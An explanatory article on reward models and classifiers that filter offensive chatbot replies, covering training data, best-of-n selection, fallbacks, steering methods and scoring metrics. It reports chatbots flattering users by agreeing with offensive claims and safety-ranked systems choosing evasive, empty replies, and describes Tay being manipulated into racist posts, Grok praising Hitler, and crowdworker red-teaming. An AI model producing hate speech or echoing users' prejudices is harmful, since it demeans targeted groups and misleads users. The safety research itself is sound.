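# Reward models for filtering offensive outputs from dialogue systems

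## Why would a chatbot need a reward model to avoid offensive replies?

A chatbot, or dialogue system, is a program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. Most chatbots now use a neural network trained to predict the next word in a very large body of human writing, including some conversations from public forums. This training produces fluent replies, but also offensive ones, because the writing includes people insulting one another. Developers can add a second model that scores how offensive or acceptable a reply is. They can use the score to block a reply, choose among several, or retrain the chatbot. The second model is called a reward model when its score is used for choosing or training. The name comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system changes its behaviour to increase a numerical reward.

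### What chatbots learn from human conversation

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, measured how much offensive language a chatbot picks up from its training text. They had a model trained on 1.5 billion Reddit examples continue 2,000 Reddit conversations, then ran an automatic classifier on the replies. The classifier flagged 19.3% of the model's replies as offensive, compared with 16.5% of the replies Reddit users had written. After further training on smaller sets of polite conversations written by crowdworkers, the classifier flagged 10.0% of the model's replies.

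A chatbot learns more than insults from its training data. It often copies the wording of the message it answers, which may be hostile, and it tends to agree with the user. In one test by Xu and colleagues, a user said that old people were gross, and the chatbot agreed.

*Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traced this agreeableness to the data. The researchers collected 2,000 Reddit threads, added replies from two language models of the time, DialoGPT and GPT-3, and asked five crowdworkers per thread to mark which comments were offensive and which replies agreed with earlier comments. Among the human replies, 42% of those that followed an offensive comment agreed with it, against 13% of those that followed a harmless one. The researchers suspect that Reddit users mostly ignore an offensive comment unless they share its view, which skews the replies toward agreement. A model that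 imitates those replies learns the same skew, and DialoGPT and GPT-3 were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a harmless one. The crowdworkers often disagreed about what counts as agreement, though their pooled labels matched a careful annotator's well on a sample of 40 threads. Both models predate the safety training that developers now give their chatbots, so the figures reflect plain imitation of a forum rather than the behavior of current assistants.

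### Tay and Grok

A chatbot's offensive replies can have causes besides its training text. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter to imitate the casual speech of a young American. Within hours, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the account was repeating users' racist messages and then producing its own. Microsoft suspended the experiment and deleted as many as 96,000 tweets.

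The usual explanation is that users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be racist. *A Reinforcement Learning-based Offensive semantics Censorship System for Chatbots* (Cai, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes this as an attack on the way Tay learned from its conversations. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on "a vulnerability" but did not disclose which one. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016), some of the tweets came from users asking Tay to repeat what they had written, which requires no learning. Learning from users may well explain the other tweets, but the public record does not establish this.

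On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days before, xAI had added a line to its published instructions telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, as Czopek (2025) notes in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) and by Willison (2025), the company blamed a later update, made on the night of July 7, that brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. These included lines telling the chatbot to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, to keep the reply engaging, and not to be afraid of offending people. By xAI's account, these lines made Grok amplify whatever hate speech a thread already contained. That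 explanation fits many of the posts, but it fits less well with the Nazi references that, as Engadget reports, sometimes appeared without any prompting.

Tay's offensive replies came at least partly from users' manipulation, and Grok's came from its operator's own instructions. Cleaning the training text alone would not stop a chatbot from repeating a user's slur or following a bad instruction. Scoring each reply before it is sent works whatever the cause, provided that the scorer recognises the offence.

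### Offensive input and offensive output

Both incidents involve hostile users as well as hostile replies, and it helps to distinguish them. An offensive input is a user's message that insults, harasses or invites offensive talk. An offensive output is a chatbot reply that is offensive in itself or because of the message it answers. Either can occur without the other, so there are four combinations, each illustrated here with an invented exchange.

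| | Inoffensive output | Offensive output |
|---|---|---|
| Inoffensive input | A user asks how long to boil an egg, and the chatbot suggests eight minutes. | A user asks how long to boil an egg, and the chatbot answers that only an idiot would have to ask. |
| Offensive input | A user calls the chatbot a useless tin can, and the chatbot offers to try the question again. | A user writes that everyone from the next valley is a born thief, and the chatbot replies that this is a very good point and wishes the user a pleasant day. |

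The reply about the valley contains no rude word and would be polite in almost any other conversation. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, call this failure the yea-sayer effect, or ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot that reflected users' own words back to them. They distinguish it from the instigator effect, or Tay effect, in which the system produces the harmful content itself. A developer can reduce instigation by changing the data or the model, but avoiding the yea-sayer effect requires the system to recognise what the user has just said. A scorer therefore has to consider the user's message as well as the reply.

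Inoffensive messages that draw offensive replies are a practical problem for chatbots. When Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot, many began by swearing at it. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics, the workers' messages became less offensive, but the chatbot's replies became more so. A filter that screened only users' messages would have flagged fewer messages even as the replies got worse.

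### Why word lists and clean data fall short

The simplest way to keep offensive language out of replies is to ban a list of words. Xu and colleagues tried two such lists on their chatbot, which had been trained to be polite, blocking the listed phrases as it wrote each reply so that it had to find other wording. The listed words disappeared, but the chatbot still wrote offensive replies using permitted words. The share of replies that the classifier flagged fell only from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with the other.

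DialoGPT still produced offensive replies after its developers removed Reddit threads containing offensive phrases from its training data. Baheti and colleagues checked its replies against a lexicon of 378 bad words and expressions. Of the replies that crowdworkers had judged offensive, only 3.35%, or about six out of 179, contained a listed term, compared with 66% of the offensive replies written by Reddit users. The filter had removed the profanity but left most of the offence, much of it personal attacks. Word lists also flag harmless replies, because many listed words are inoffensive in some contexts.

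A more thorough approach is to clean the training text with a classifier instead of a list, so that the chatbot never learns from offensive material. This reduces unprovoked offence. Xu and colleagues trained a smaller chatbot from scratch on Reddit data after removing every example that a safety classifier flagged, and the share of flagged replies dropped from 15.9% to 5.8%. Abusive users remain a problem, and a third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot, according to a figure cited in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026). Clean text contains no examples of how to answer abuse, so a model trained on it may copy the user or agree. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018), in *#MeToo Alexa*, saw something similar when they tested how chatbots respond to sexual harassment. Systems that had learned from data, including one they had trained on "clean" data themselves, could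 come across as flirtatious and sometimes retaliated.

Polite training data also gave little protection under provocation. On a test set of 180 deliberately hostile dialogues, the chatbot that Xu and colleagues had trained further on courteous conversation gave acceptable replies 55.0% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the raw Reddit model.

More recent experiments suggest that filtering the training text can even make a model less safe. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of web text, gave each the same safety training, and then trained it a little more on school mathematics to see whether the safety held. The model trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the one trained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%. Adding material was more effective than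 filtering. Compliance fell to 20.0% when the training text included harmful passages rewritten to explain their context, example refusals, and essays on why the harmful content was wrong. The harmful requests in these tests went well beyond insults to include topics such as fraud and hacking, so the result bears on offensive replies only indirectly.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about one billion parameters on clean web text, and others on the same text plus a growing share of posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100 on prompts about minority groups. At first, the model with 10% 4chan text was more toxic, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 for the clean one. After preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and marks the better one, the 4chan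 model was less toxic, scoring 27.5 against 38.9. The researchers think that a model trained on few toxic examples entangles the concept of toxicity with unrelated ones, which makes it hard to suppress separately. In support, they found that simple classifiers identified toxic text more accurately from the internal activations of a model trained with 4chan data. At 20% 4chan text, toxicity after preference training had begun to rise again. With ordinary fine-tuning on good examples instead of preference training, the advantage of adding 4chan data was under two points.

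These models are small, so their results don't show that a large developer should seek out abusive text for training. But the results are consistent with *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which found that removing text related to biological threats gave models lasting protection against acquiring that knowledge, while comparable filtering seemed to give no such protection against toxicity. A plausible reason is that dangerous science consists of particular facts that a model can lack, whereas a model needs only ordinary words and a target to produce an insult.

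Cleaning the training text is also never complete. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) notes that web-scale training text still contains explicit and implicit toxic material, and proposes rewriting it instead of deleting it. In practice, developers filter the text and then also train the model for safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual and other unsuitable content from the training text, then training a separate safety model and merging its behaviour into the final model.

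### What a score can change

If neither the words nor the training text can be relied on, what remains is to judge whole replies. To see what a score can do with them, it helps to describe the chatbot as a policy, that is, as a probability distribution over replies to a given message. The chatbot builds a reply *y* to a message *x* one word at a time, drawing each word according to the message and the words so far, so the probability of the whole reply is a product:

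$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Because the policy is a distribution, the same message can lead to different replies. When the chatbot drafts several replies before sending one, each draft is a candidate reply.

Suppose a chatbot answers a certain message with a helpful reply with probability 0.6, a dull one with probability 0.3 and an insult with probability 0.1, and a reward model ranks the three correctly. The reward model's scores can be used in three ways.

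A reward model can block a single offensive reply. It scores each reply the chatbot drafts, and if the score is too low, the system sends a prepared fallback instead. If one user in ten would have received an insult, that user gets the fallback and the other nine get the same replies they would have got anyway.

The system can also use the reward model to choose between replies. If the chatbot drafts two candidates independently and the system sends the one with the better score, an insult goes out only when both drafts are insults, which happens with probability 0.01. The helpful reply now goes out with probability 0.84, because one helpful draft is enough. The chatbot is unchanged, but the distribution of replies that users receive improves, even when neither draft is an insult.

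Developers can also use the reward model's scores to train the chatbot. Training adjusts its weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable and insults become rare, even before any filter is applied. Because the same weights produce every reply, training also changes the replies to messages that nobody scored, including some where the change may be unwelcome.

Cai and colleagues use one reward model both to filter a chatbot's replies and to retrain it. The model gives each candidate reply a score between −1 and 1. The system discards candidates that score 0 or below and sends the user the best of the rest. The same score serves as the reward for retraining a chatbot that has picked up offensive language from its users, so the developer doesn't have to go back to an earlier version.

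The choice between a separate scorer and retraining depends partly on engineering. Xu and colleagues point out that a developer can improve a separate scorer without changing the chatbot. But running two models costs more, and anyone who downloads a published chatbot can leave the scorer out. Retraining builds safety into the chatbot's weights, so it is included in the download, but later training can weaken it. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, models with standard pretraining looked safe after safety training, but a little extra training on mathematics nearly quadrupled how often they complied with harmful requests.

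## How does a system choose one reply out of several?

A system that chooses between replies runs the same procedure for every message:

1. The chatbot drafts *n* candidate replies to the user's message *x*.
2. The scorer takes each draft together with the message and returns a safety score.
3. A threshold filter discards every draft whose safety score is too low.
4. The system ranks the remaining drafts, either by the safety score or by a separate quality score, and sends the one at the top.
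5. If no draft is left, the system sends a fallback reply.

If *s* is the safety score, *q* the score used for ranking and τ the threshold, the system sends

$$y^* = \underset{y_i \,:\, s(x,\, y_i)\, \ge\, \tau}{\arg\max}\; q(x, y_i)$$

or the fallback reply if no candidate reaches τ. Best-of-n selection in its plain form has no threshold, so the highest-scoring draft goes out even if its score is terrible. Researchers also call it reranking or rejection sampling.

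Suppose the chatbot drafts four replies to the earlier message that called everyone from the next valley a born thief. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| Candidate reply | Safety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees that this is a very good point | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Disagrees, and asks whether something was stolen | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Says it doesn't know what to say | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Calls the user an idiot | 0.05 | 0.30 |

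A safety threshold of 0.5 removes the agreement and the insult. If the system ranks the other two replies by safety, it sends the one in which it says it doesn't know what to say, because a reply with no content is unlikely to offend. If it ranks them by quality, it sends the disagreement. Without the threshold, it would have sent the agreement when ranking by quality.

A fixed threshold works only if a score means the same thing for every message. This is roughly true of a classifier's estimated probability of offence, but not of many reward models' scores, because those models learn from people's choices between replies to the same message. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) points out that such scores are comparable only between replies to the same message. A kind reply in one conversation may get the same score as the mildest of several insults in another.

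### One draft and a fallback

In 2020 Xu and colleagues built the simplest version, which drafts a single reply instead of ranking several. A safety classifier checks the user's message and the chatbot's draft, and if it flags either, the system sends a fallback reply. The researchers tried both a fixed sentence apologising for not knowing what to say and a change of subject to a random topic from a list of 1,087 safe ones. When a user mocked old people, for example, the system proposed talking about the musician Gary Numan. The fallback becomes part of the conversation, so the chatbot can carry on with the new topic.

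On the researchers' hostile test dialogues, filtering replies with a standard safety classifier and changing the subject raised the share of acceptable replies from 55.0% to 87.2%. The share reached 94.4% when the classifier was also trained on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. This system changed the subject in only 0.3% of its replies in ordinary conversations, though it could have reached the same score by doing so constantly. Adding another classifier for sensitive topics, such as politics and religion, raised the acceptable share to 96.6%, but the system then changed the subject in 4.8% of its ordinary replies.

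Crowdworkers who compared whole conversations showed no significant preference between the filtered and unfiltered chatbots. Xu and colleagues also trained versions of the chatbot to produce the fallback themselves. The fixed apology made conversations significantly less engaging, but the change of subject did not.

### Ranking by safety or by quality

A system that drafts several replies may find a good one instead of using a fallback reply, but the developer must decide how to rank them. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe a system at the AI company Anthropic that drafted 16 replies to each message and ranked them by harmlessness. The scorer had learned from testers' choices of the more harmful of two replies. The tester saw the two highest-ranked drafts and again picked the more harmful one.

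The researchers had 324 crowdworkers try to provoke this system and three others, including one retrained with the same scorer. The chatbot that chose from 16 drafts was the hardest to provoke, although at the largest model size the retrained chatbot's harmlessness scores were just as good. The researchers observed that the selected replies tended to be harmless because they were evasive, even though the scorer had also been trained on helpfulness.

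Google's LaMDA chatbot used safety only as a filter. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, trained one model both to write replies and to predict how crowdworkers would rate them. The system discarded drafts whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by quality:

$$q = 3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

The last two terms penalise empty replies, which can easily be sensible. In earlier work, a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on sensibleness.

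Before this training, LaMDA drafted 16 candidates and chose one by probability and length alone. Crowdworkers judged 88.0% of its replies to provocative test messages safe. With the filter and the quality ranking, that figure rose to 94.6%, and the share of sensible replies on a separate test rose from 80.2% to 92.8%. The final version, which could also look up facts, reached 95.2% for safety. The results show that a system can become safer without becoming duller, though the gains didn't come from filtering alone, because the researchers had also retrained the chatbot on 800,000 conversation turns that passed the same scorers.

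DeepMind's Sparrow combined safety and quality into a single score. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, had it draft eight replies to each message, four of them using results from a web search. One scorer predicted which reply people would prefer, and another estimated the probability *r*ᵢ that the reply followed each of *m* rules, such as a ban on threats. The system sent the draft with the highest value of

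$$R = \frac{e^{p}}{e^{p} + e^{\bar p}} \left( \prod_{i=1}^{m} r_i \right)^{1/m}$$

where *p* is the reply's preference score and *p̄* the average preference score. The first factor is the estimated probability that people would prefer this reply to an average one. The second is the geometric mean of the rule scores.

The geometric mean makes the formula lenient about a single violation, even though the formula multiplies the scores. Sparrow had 23 rules. If a draft certainly follows 22 of them but has only a 1% chance of following the rule against insults, its rule factor is 0.01 to the power 1/23, or about 0.82. If people would prefer this draft to an average reply 65% of the time, it scores 0.53 and beats an average reply that breaks no rule, which scores 0.50. A threshold on each rule would have removed the draft.

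Crowdworkers who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Glaese and colleagues had also retrained this chatbot with the scores, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Sparrow did not improve on some rules, including the ban on insults. The researchers suspect they had too little training data, because they had limited the collection of distressing examples to protect their raters. They also note that many of the people who supplied preferences had never worked on the rules and may have unknowingly chosen replies that broke them; the lenient formula would let such preferences through.

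A system can rank drafts by a single score that includes a penalty for serious violations. For example, *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, a 2025 paper on safety training, describes choosing the draft with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for estimated harm above a set limit. A large enough penalty works much like a filter, except that the system still sends a reply when every draft is bad.

### Why failures gather around hostile users

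No ranking rule helps if every draft is offensive, which is far more likely for some messages than for others. The polite chatbot that Xu and colleagues tested failed in nearly half of the hostile test dialogues, but a classifier flagged only 1.8% of its replies in friendly conversations between crowdworkers.

An invented example shows what this does to selection. Suppose 95% of messages are easy, with a 1% chance that any given draft is offensive, and 5% are hard, with a 90% chance. If the chatbot drafts one reply, the offence rate is

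$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 5.45\%$$

Now suppose the system drafts eight replies independently and has a perfect scorer, so an offensive reply goes out only if all eight are offensive. For an easy message this practically never happens. For a hard one the probability is 0.9⁸, or 43%, which makes the overall offence rate 0.05 × 0.43, or about 2.2%. Applying the average rate of 5.45% to every message would instead give 0.0545⁸, or less than one in ten billion.

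Choosing from eight drafts cut the offence rate by 60%, but almost all of the remaining offensive replies go to hard messages, up from 83% with one draft. Drafts for the same message share whatever made the first one offensive. With a perfect scorer, it would take 44 drafts to bring the failure rate on hard messages below 1%.

Eight drafts are not enough for a hard message. Jacobson and colleagues rate each reply by its percentile among all the replies the chatbot might give to that message. The best of *n* independent drafts has an expected percentile of *n*/(*n* + 1), which is about the 89th for eight drafts. On a hard message, the bottom 90% of replies are offensive, so a reply at the 89th percentile is still offensive.

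Drafting different kinds of reply can therefore help more than drafting more of the same kind. In *Reducing Offensive Replies in Open Domain Dialogue Systems*, Uchida, Homma and colleagues (2022) took candidate replies from several chatbots, each specialised to avoid one category of offence, and sent the least offensive. This reduced the chatbot DialoGPT's rate of offensive replies to less than 1%, compared with 9.8% for a leading rival method. In the example, a specialised chatbot lowers the 90% itself.

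Real scorers also make mistakes, and the same error rates leave a much larger share of offensive drafts when the messages are hard. Suppose a filter catches 80% of offensive drafts and wrongly blocks 5% of clean ones. If 900 of 1,000 drafts answering hard messages are offensive, 180 of those pass, along with 95 of the 100 clean ones, so about 65% of the drafts that pass are offensive. If only 10 of 1,000 drafts answering easy messages are offensive, two of those pass, along with about 940 clean ones, so only 0.2% of the drafts that pass are offensive. A developer who tested this filter mostly on friendly conversations would therefore overestimate how well it works on hard messages.

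With this filter, the fallback reply prevents offensive replies in hostile conversations better than extra drafts do. If the chatbot drafts one reply to a hard message, an offensive reply goes out 18% of the time and the fallback goes out 72.5% of the time. With eight drafts, at least one passes the filter 92% of the time. If the quality ranking doesn't separate the offensive drafts that pass from the clean ones, an offensive reply goes out for about 60% of hard messages, because each extra draft gives the filter another chance to pass an offensive reply before the system uses the fallback. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also found that selection became less reliable with more candidates on other tasks, the first on hard prompts and the second on school mathematics.

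A better rule would use the number of rejected drafts as a sign that the message is hard. Suppose the system sent the fallback whenever the filter rejected at least four of the eight drafts. If the filter's mistakes on different drafts were independent, the system would send the fallback for 96% of hard messages and fewer than 0.1% of easy ones. Real scorers tend to make the same mistake on similar drafts, so the gain would be smaller. Checking the user's message directly, as Xu and colleagues did, serves the same purpose and needs only one draft.

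### Cost, delay and current practice

Writing eight drafts takes about eight times as much computing as writing one, but it needn't take eight times as long, because a server can write them in parallel and process the user's message only once. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which selects between drafts to fix a different problem, reports a modest extra delay for two drafts, despite the doubled computing.

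Larger batches are slower because the system has to wait for the longest draft, and on a busy server some drafts have to queue. The user also can't watch the reply appear word by word, since the system can't choose a draft until it has scored them all.

Scoring replies can take little extra computation or memory. LaMDA used the same model to write and score replies, so rating a finished draft meant processing only a few more words. Sparrow's scorers shared their first 64 layers with the chatbot and differed only in the last 16, which saved memory.

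A system can save most of the computing by drafting a second reply only if the filter rejects the first, and so on up to a limit. With the imperfect filter above and a limit of eight, this takes about 1.2 drafts per message on average. But a user whose message is hard waits for several drafts in turn, and the system no longer picks the best of a group. Jacobson and colleagues argue that doubling the delay to halve the computing is rarely worthwhile in a live service. They propose drafting a batch of replies at once, then a second batch only if the first came back quickly and its best score is low. In simulations, this matched the reward of ordinary best-of-n selection with less computing and delay combined.

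It is unclear how many commercial chatbots chose among several drafts in 2025 and 2026. Jacobson and colleagues mention that some deployed applications do so, but the two works they cite date from 2023. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* states that most production systems already have safety guardrails and content filters. Filtering a single reply therefore appears common, while best-of-n selection in live chat is poorly documented.

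The extra computation is a plausible reason to avoid selecting from several replies. Glaese and colleagues note that selection adds computation to every reply, whereas retraining takes a lot of computation once and then adds none. Developers can also combine the two, and Sparrow performed best with both.

### Steering a reply while the chatbot writes it

Selection can only work with what the chatbot has drafted. A developer can instead use a scorer to influence the writing itself. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, added a classifier to the chatbot's final layer. At each step, the chatbot estimates how probable each possible next word *w* is, and the classifier estimates the probability that the reply stays acceptable with that word. The system combines the two:

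$$P(w) \propto P_{\text{chatbot}}(w) \cdot P_{\text{acceptable}}(w)^{\gamma}$$

A larger γ gives the classifier more influence, and setting it to zero restores the ordinary chatbot.

The researchers compared DIRECTOR with reranking finished drafts. They used toxic Wikipedia comments as the users' messages, and a separate classifier labeled the replies as safe or unsafe. The unmodified chatbot gave safe replies 60.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for reranking and 90.3% for DIRECTOR. The unmodified chatbot took 0.23 seconds per reply, reranking took 0.25 and DIRECTOR took 0.32. People who checked 150 cases found 107 of DIRECTOR's replies safe, compared with 54 of the unmodified chatbot's.

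However, steering is not always better than selection. Two earlier steering methods, which ran a separate classifier on possible next words, took 2.0 and 3.7 seconds per reply and were no safer than reranking. DIRECTOR also requires training the chatbot and classifier together, so a developer can't simply attach it to an existing system.

A system can also intervene in the reasoning that some models write out before answering. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) inserts a phrase about safety into the reasoning, samples several short continuations and keeps one. This added only about 9% to the writing time for an eight-billion-parameter model, because the system samples short passages instead of complete replies.

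A more recent method, TIDE, needs no training at all. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, adjust the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its words inside the model. The system first writes a continuation and sends it to a toxicity scorer. If the score is 0.5 or more, it adds small random changes to the embeddings, writes a new continuation for each changed version, and compares the scores. From these it estimates the direction in which toxicity rises most steeply:

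$$g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i$$

Here *X* is the matrix of embeddings, Φ(*X*) is the toxicity of the resulting continuation, *U*ᵢ is a random change and μ is its size. The system moves the embeddings a step in the opposite direction and repeats this until the toxicity score falls below 0.5. The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the original words.

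Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on 1,199 provocative openings that a model had to continue for 20 tokens, or word pieces. With the older model GPT-2 Large, TIDE cut the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in three from 63.9% to 0.3%, but made the text somewhat less fluent. A competing method that steers the text word by word cut the share to 4.6% at its strongest setting, with a greater loss of fluency. TIDE took up to about nine seconds, a long wait for a chat reply, while the competing method took about one second.

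These results are biased in TIDE's favor because the same scorer was used to decide when it should stop and to grade its output. The researchers repeated the comparison with a different grader, and TIDE still produced less toxic text than the other methods at similar fluency. The tests used models without safety training and had them continue a text instead of answering a user, so the method may perform differently in conversation.

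The researchers also didn't compare TIDE with best-of-n selection, even though TIDE writes and scores many complete continuations. With 16 random changes, the setting for one of the larger models, each step takes 17 continuations, and three steps take about 50. Choosing the best of 50 independent drafts would take about as much computation. Best-of-n selection would probably have done badly in the main tests, because the models almost always picked the most probable next word and the drafts would have been nearly identical. The researchers also tested TIDE with more varied output, and a comparison in that setting would show whether steering is worth its extra complexity.

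## How is offensiveness scored, and must the scorer see what the user said?

To build a scorer, developers collect comments or replies, ask people to label each one as offensive or acceptable, and train a model to predict the labels. The model is usually a language network that turns the text into a list of numbers *h*, with a final layer that turns those numbers into a probability of offence:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

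Training adjusts the weights *w* and *b*, along with the network itself, to reduce the average loss over the labelled examples:

$$L = -\left[\, t \log p + (1 - t) \log (1 - p) \,\right]$$

Here *t* is the label, 1 for offensive and 0 for acceptable, and the loss is largest when the model is confident and wrong. The label can also be a fraction, such as the share of annotators who found a comment toxic. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) uses such fractions, citing earlier work in which fractional labels produced better detectors than majority-vote labels.

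A filter then needs a threshold for *p*, above which the system discards the reply. Suppose a scorer judges 1,000 replies, 100 of them offensive. As in the earlier example, it catches 80% of the offensive replies and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 80 | 20 |
| Clean replies | 45 | 855 |

Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are offensive, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of offensive replies that the scorer flags, here 80%. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

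$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} = 0.71$$

Plain accuracy would be 93.5%, but a scorer that never flagged anything would reach 90%. F1 avoids that problem but depends on how common offensive replies are. If only 10 of the 1,000 replies were offensive, the first scorer would have a precision of about 14% and an F1 of 0.24. F1 scores from different test sets are therefore hard to compare.

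Lowering the threshold for *p* catches more offence but also blocks more clean replies. The right threshold also depends on what the score means. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer that closes at the end of 2026, adjusted its scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Even if a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean a chance of only about 2.3% in a conversation where one reply in a hundred is toxic.

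### Classifiers, comparisons and written policies

A classifier of this kind estimates whether a reply is offensive. A reward model trained on comparisons learns which of two replies to the same message people prefer. It gives each reply a score *r*, and training fits the scores to people's choices through the formula

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_1) - r(x,\,y_2))}}$$

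Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding five to the score of every reply to one message would change none of the predictions, so a fixed threshold works badly with these models. They can rank two inoffensive replies even when a classifier gives both almost the same probability, but they also learn whatever else influenced the raters, such as a preference for long answers.

A developer can also give a language model a written policy and ask whether a reply breaks it. In one set of tests, *AERIC* (2026) applied Google's ShieldGemma to each message and reply under four guidelines, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and used the highest of the four estimated probabilities of a violation as the score. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, whose benchmark appears below, call language models that judge replies "generative" reward models. They had these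 models choose directly between two replies.

A developer who uses a written policy can change the definition of offence by editing a paragraph instead of relabelling thousands of examples. Hartmann and colleagues object that this leaves the definition to whoever writes the prompt, and that developers track versions of prompts no more carefully than versions of models. Two systems that use the same judge could still measure different things if their prompts differ.

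### The same reply to different messages

Cai and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that replies "He is a great man", which is harmless if the user asked about Isaac Newton but offensive if the user asked about Osama bin Laden. They distinguish such replies from those that contain an abusive word and those that are aggressive without one, because only in the first kind does the offence depend on the user's message.

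A scorer that reads only the reply has to give both cases the same score. The best it can do is average over the messages *x* that might have come before:

$$P(\text{offensive} \mid y) = \sum_x P(x \mid y)\, P(\text{offensive} \mid x, y)$$

If half of these replies were about Newton and half about bin Laden, the ideal score would be 0.5, and any threshold would get half the cases wrong, even with more training data.

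The most common form of this problem in research on chatbots is agreement with an offensive user. In ToxiChat, a dataset of threads built by Baheti and colleagues, chatbots copied this pattern from Reddit users. When a Reddit reply agreed with an offensive comment, annotators judged the reply offensive about 91% of the time.

Making a chatbot less rude can leave its agreement with offensive comments unchanged or even increase it. Baheti and colleagues trained the chatbot DialoGPT further on replies that a classifier had marked as safe. On 500 offensive threads, the share of its replies that an automatic classifier called offensive fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but the share that agreed with the offensive comment rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. When they instead used training replies that were both safe and neutral in stance, agreement fell to 9.0%, and 18.2% of replies were offensive. When people judged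 four chatbots on 250 such threads, they found that Facebook's Blender was the least offensive but agreed the most, often opening with a sympathetic phrase such as "I know right?".

The best offence classifier trained on ToxiChat reached an F1 of 0.71. Before the researchers added outside data, a version that read the whole thread scored 0.69, compared with 0.61 for a different model that read each comment alone. The better model's earlier training on Reddit probably explains much of the difference, since the gap was wider on the opening comments of threads, which have no earlier comments to read, than on the replies. The best classifier did worse on machine-written text, with an F1 of 0.67 on GPT-3's replies and 0.49 on DialoGPT's, which is a serious weakness in a scorer meant to filter a chatbot. Detecting agreement was harder still, with an F1 below 0.5.

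### Why some studies find that context hardly matters

Other researchers have found that context changes few labels. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) showed 250 randomly chosen comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two groups of crowdworkers. One group saw each comment alone, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The majority label differed for only 13 comments (5.2%). They also trained classifiers on 20,000 comments, half of them labelled in context, and found no evidence that giving the classifiers the previous comment improved performance.

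Xenos and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,000 comments from news sites. The toxic or non-toxic label stayed the same for 94.7% of them.

These results are compatible with the evidence from chatbots because most comments are harmless with or without context. In the Wikipedia sample, context changed the label of one comment in twenty overall. But of the 16 comments that workers called toxic when they saw the context, nine had seemed harmless to the workers who saw the comment alone. The numbers are small, and with three judgements per comment in each group, some of the changes may be chance. Even so, a low overall rate of label changes doesn't show that a scorer can ignore context.

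The rarity of toxic comments also explains why the classifiers didn't improve. Of the 10,000 Wikipedia comments labelled in context, only 151 were toxic, and presumably only some of those depended on the previous comment. A model can't learn much from so few examples, and an average over thousands of ordinary comments would hide any improvement. When Xenos and colleagues gave Perspective the previous comment, its average error did not visibly change over all comments, but it fell clearly among those where context had shifted the share of raters who saw toxicity by at least a fifth.

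The studies differ on whether context makes comments seem more or less toxic. In the Wikipedia sample, context changed the labels of nine comments to toxic and four to non-toxic. In the news sample, it lowered the toxicity score of 24.3% of comments and raised that of 9.6%, although different raters labelled the comments with and without context, at different times. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) also found that context mainly changed labels from toxic to non-toxic. A scorer that ignores the conversation can therefore block harmless replies as well as pass offensive ones.

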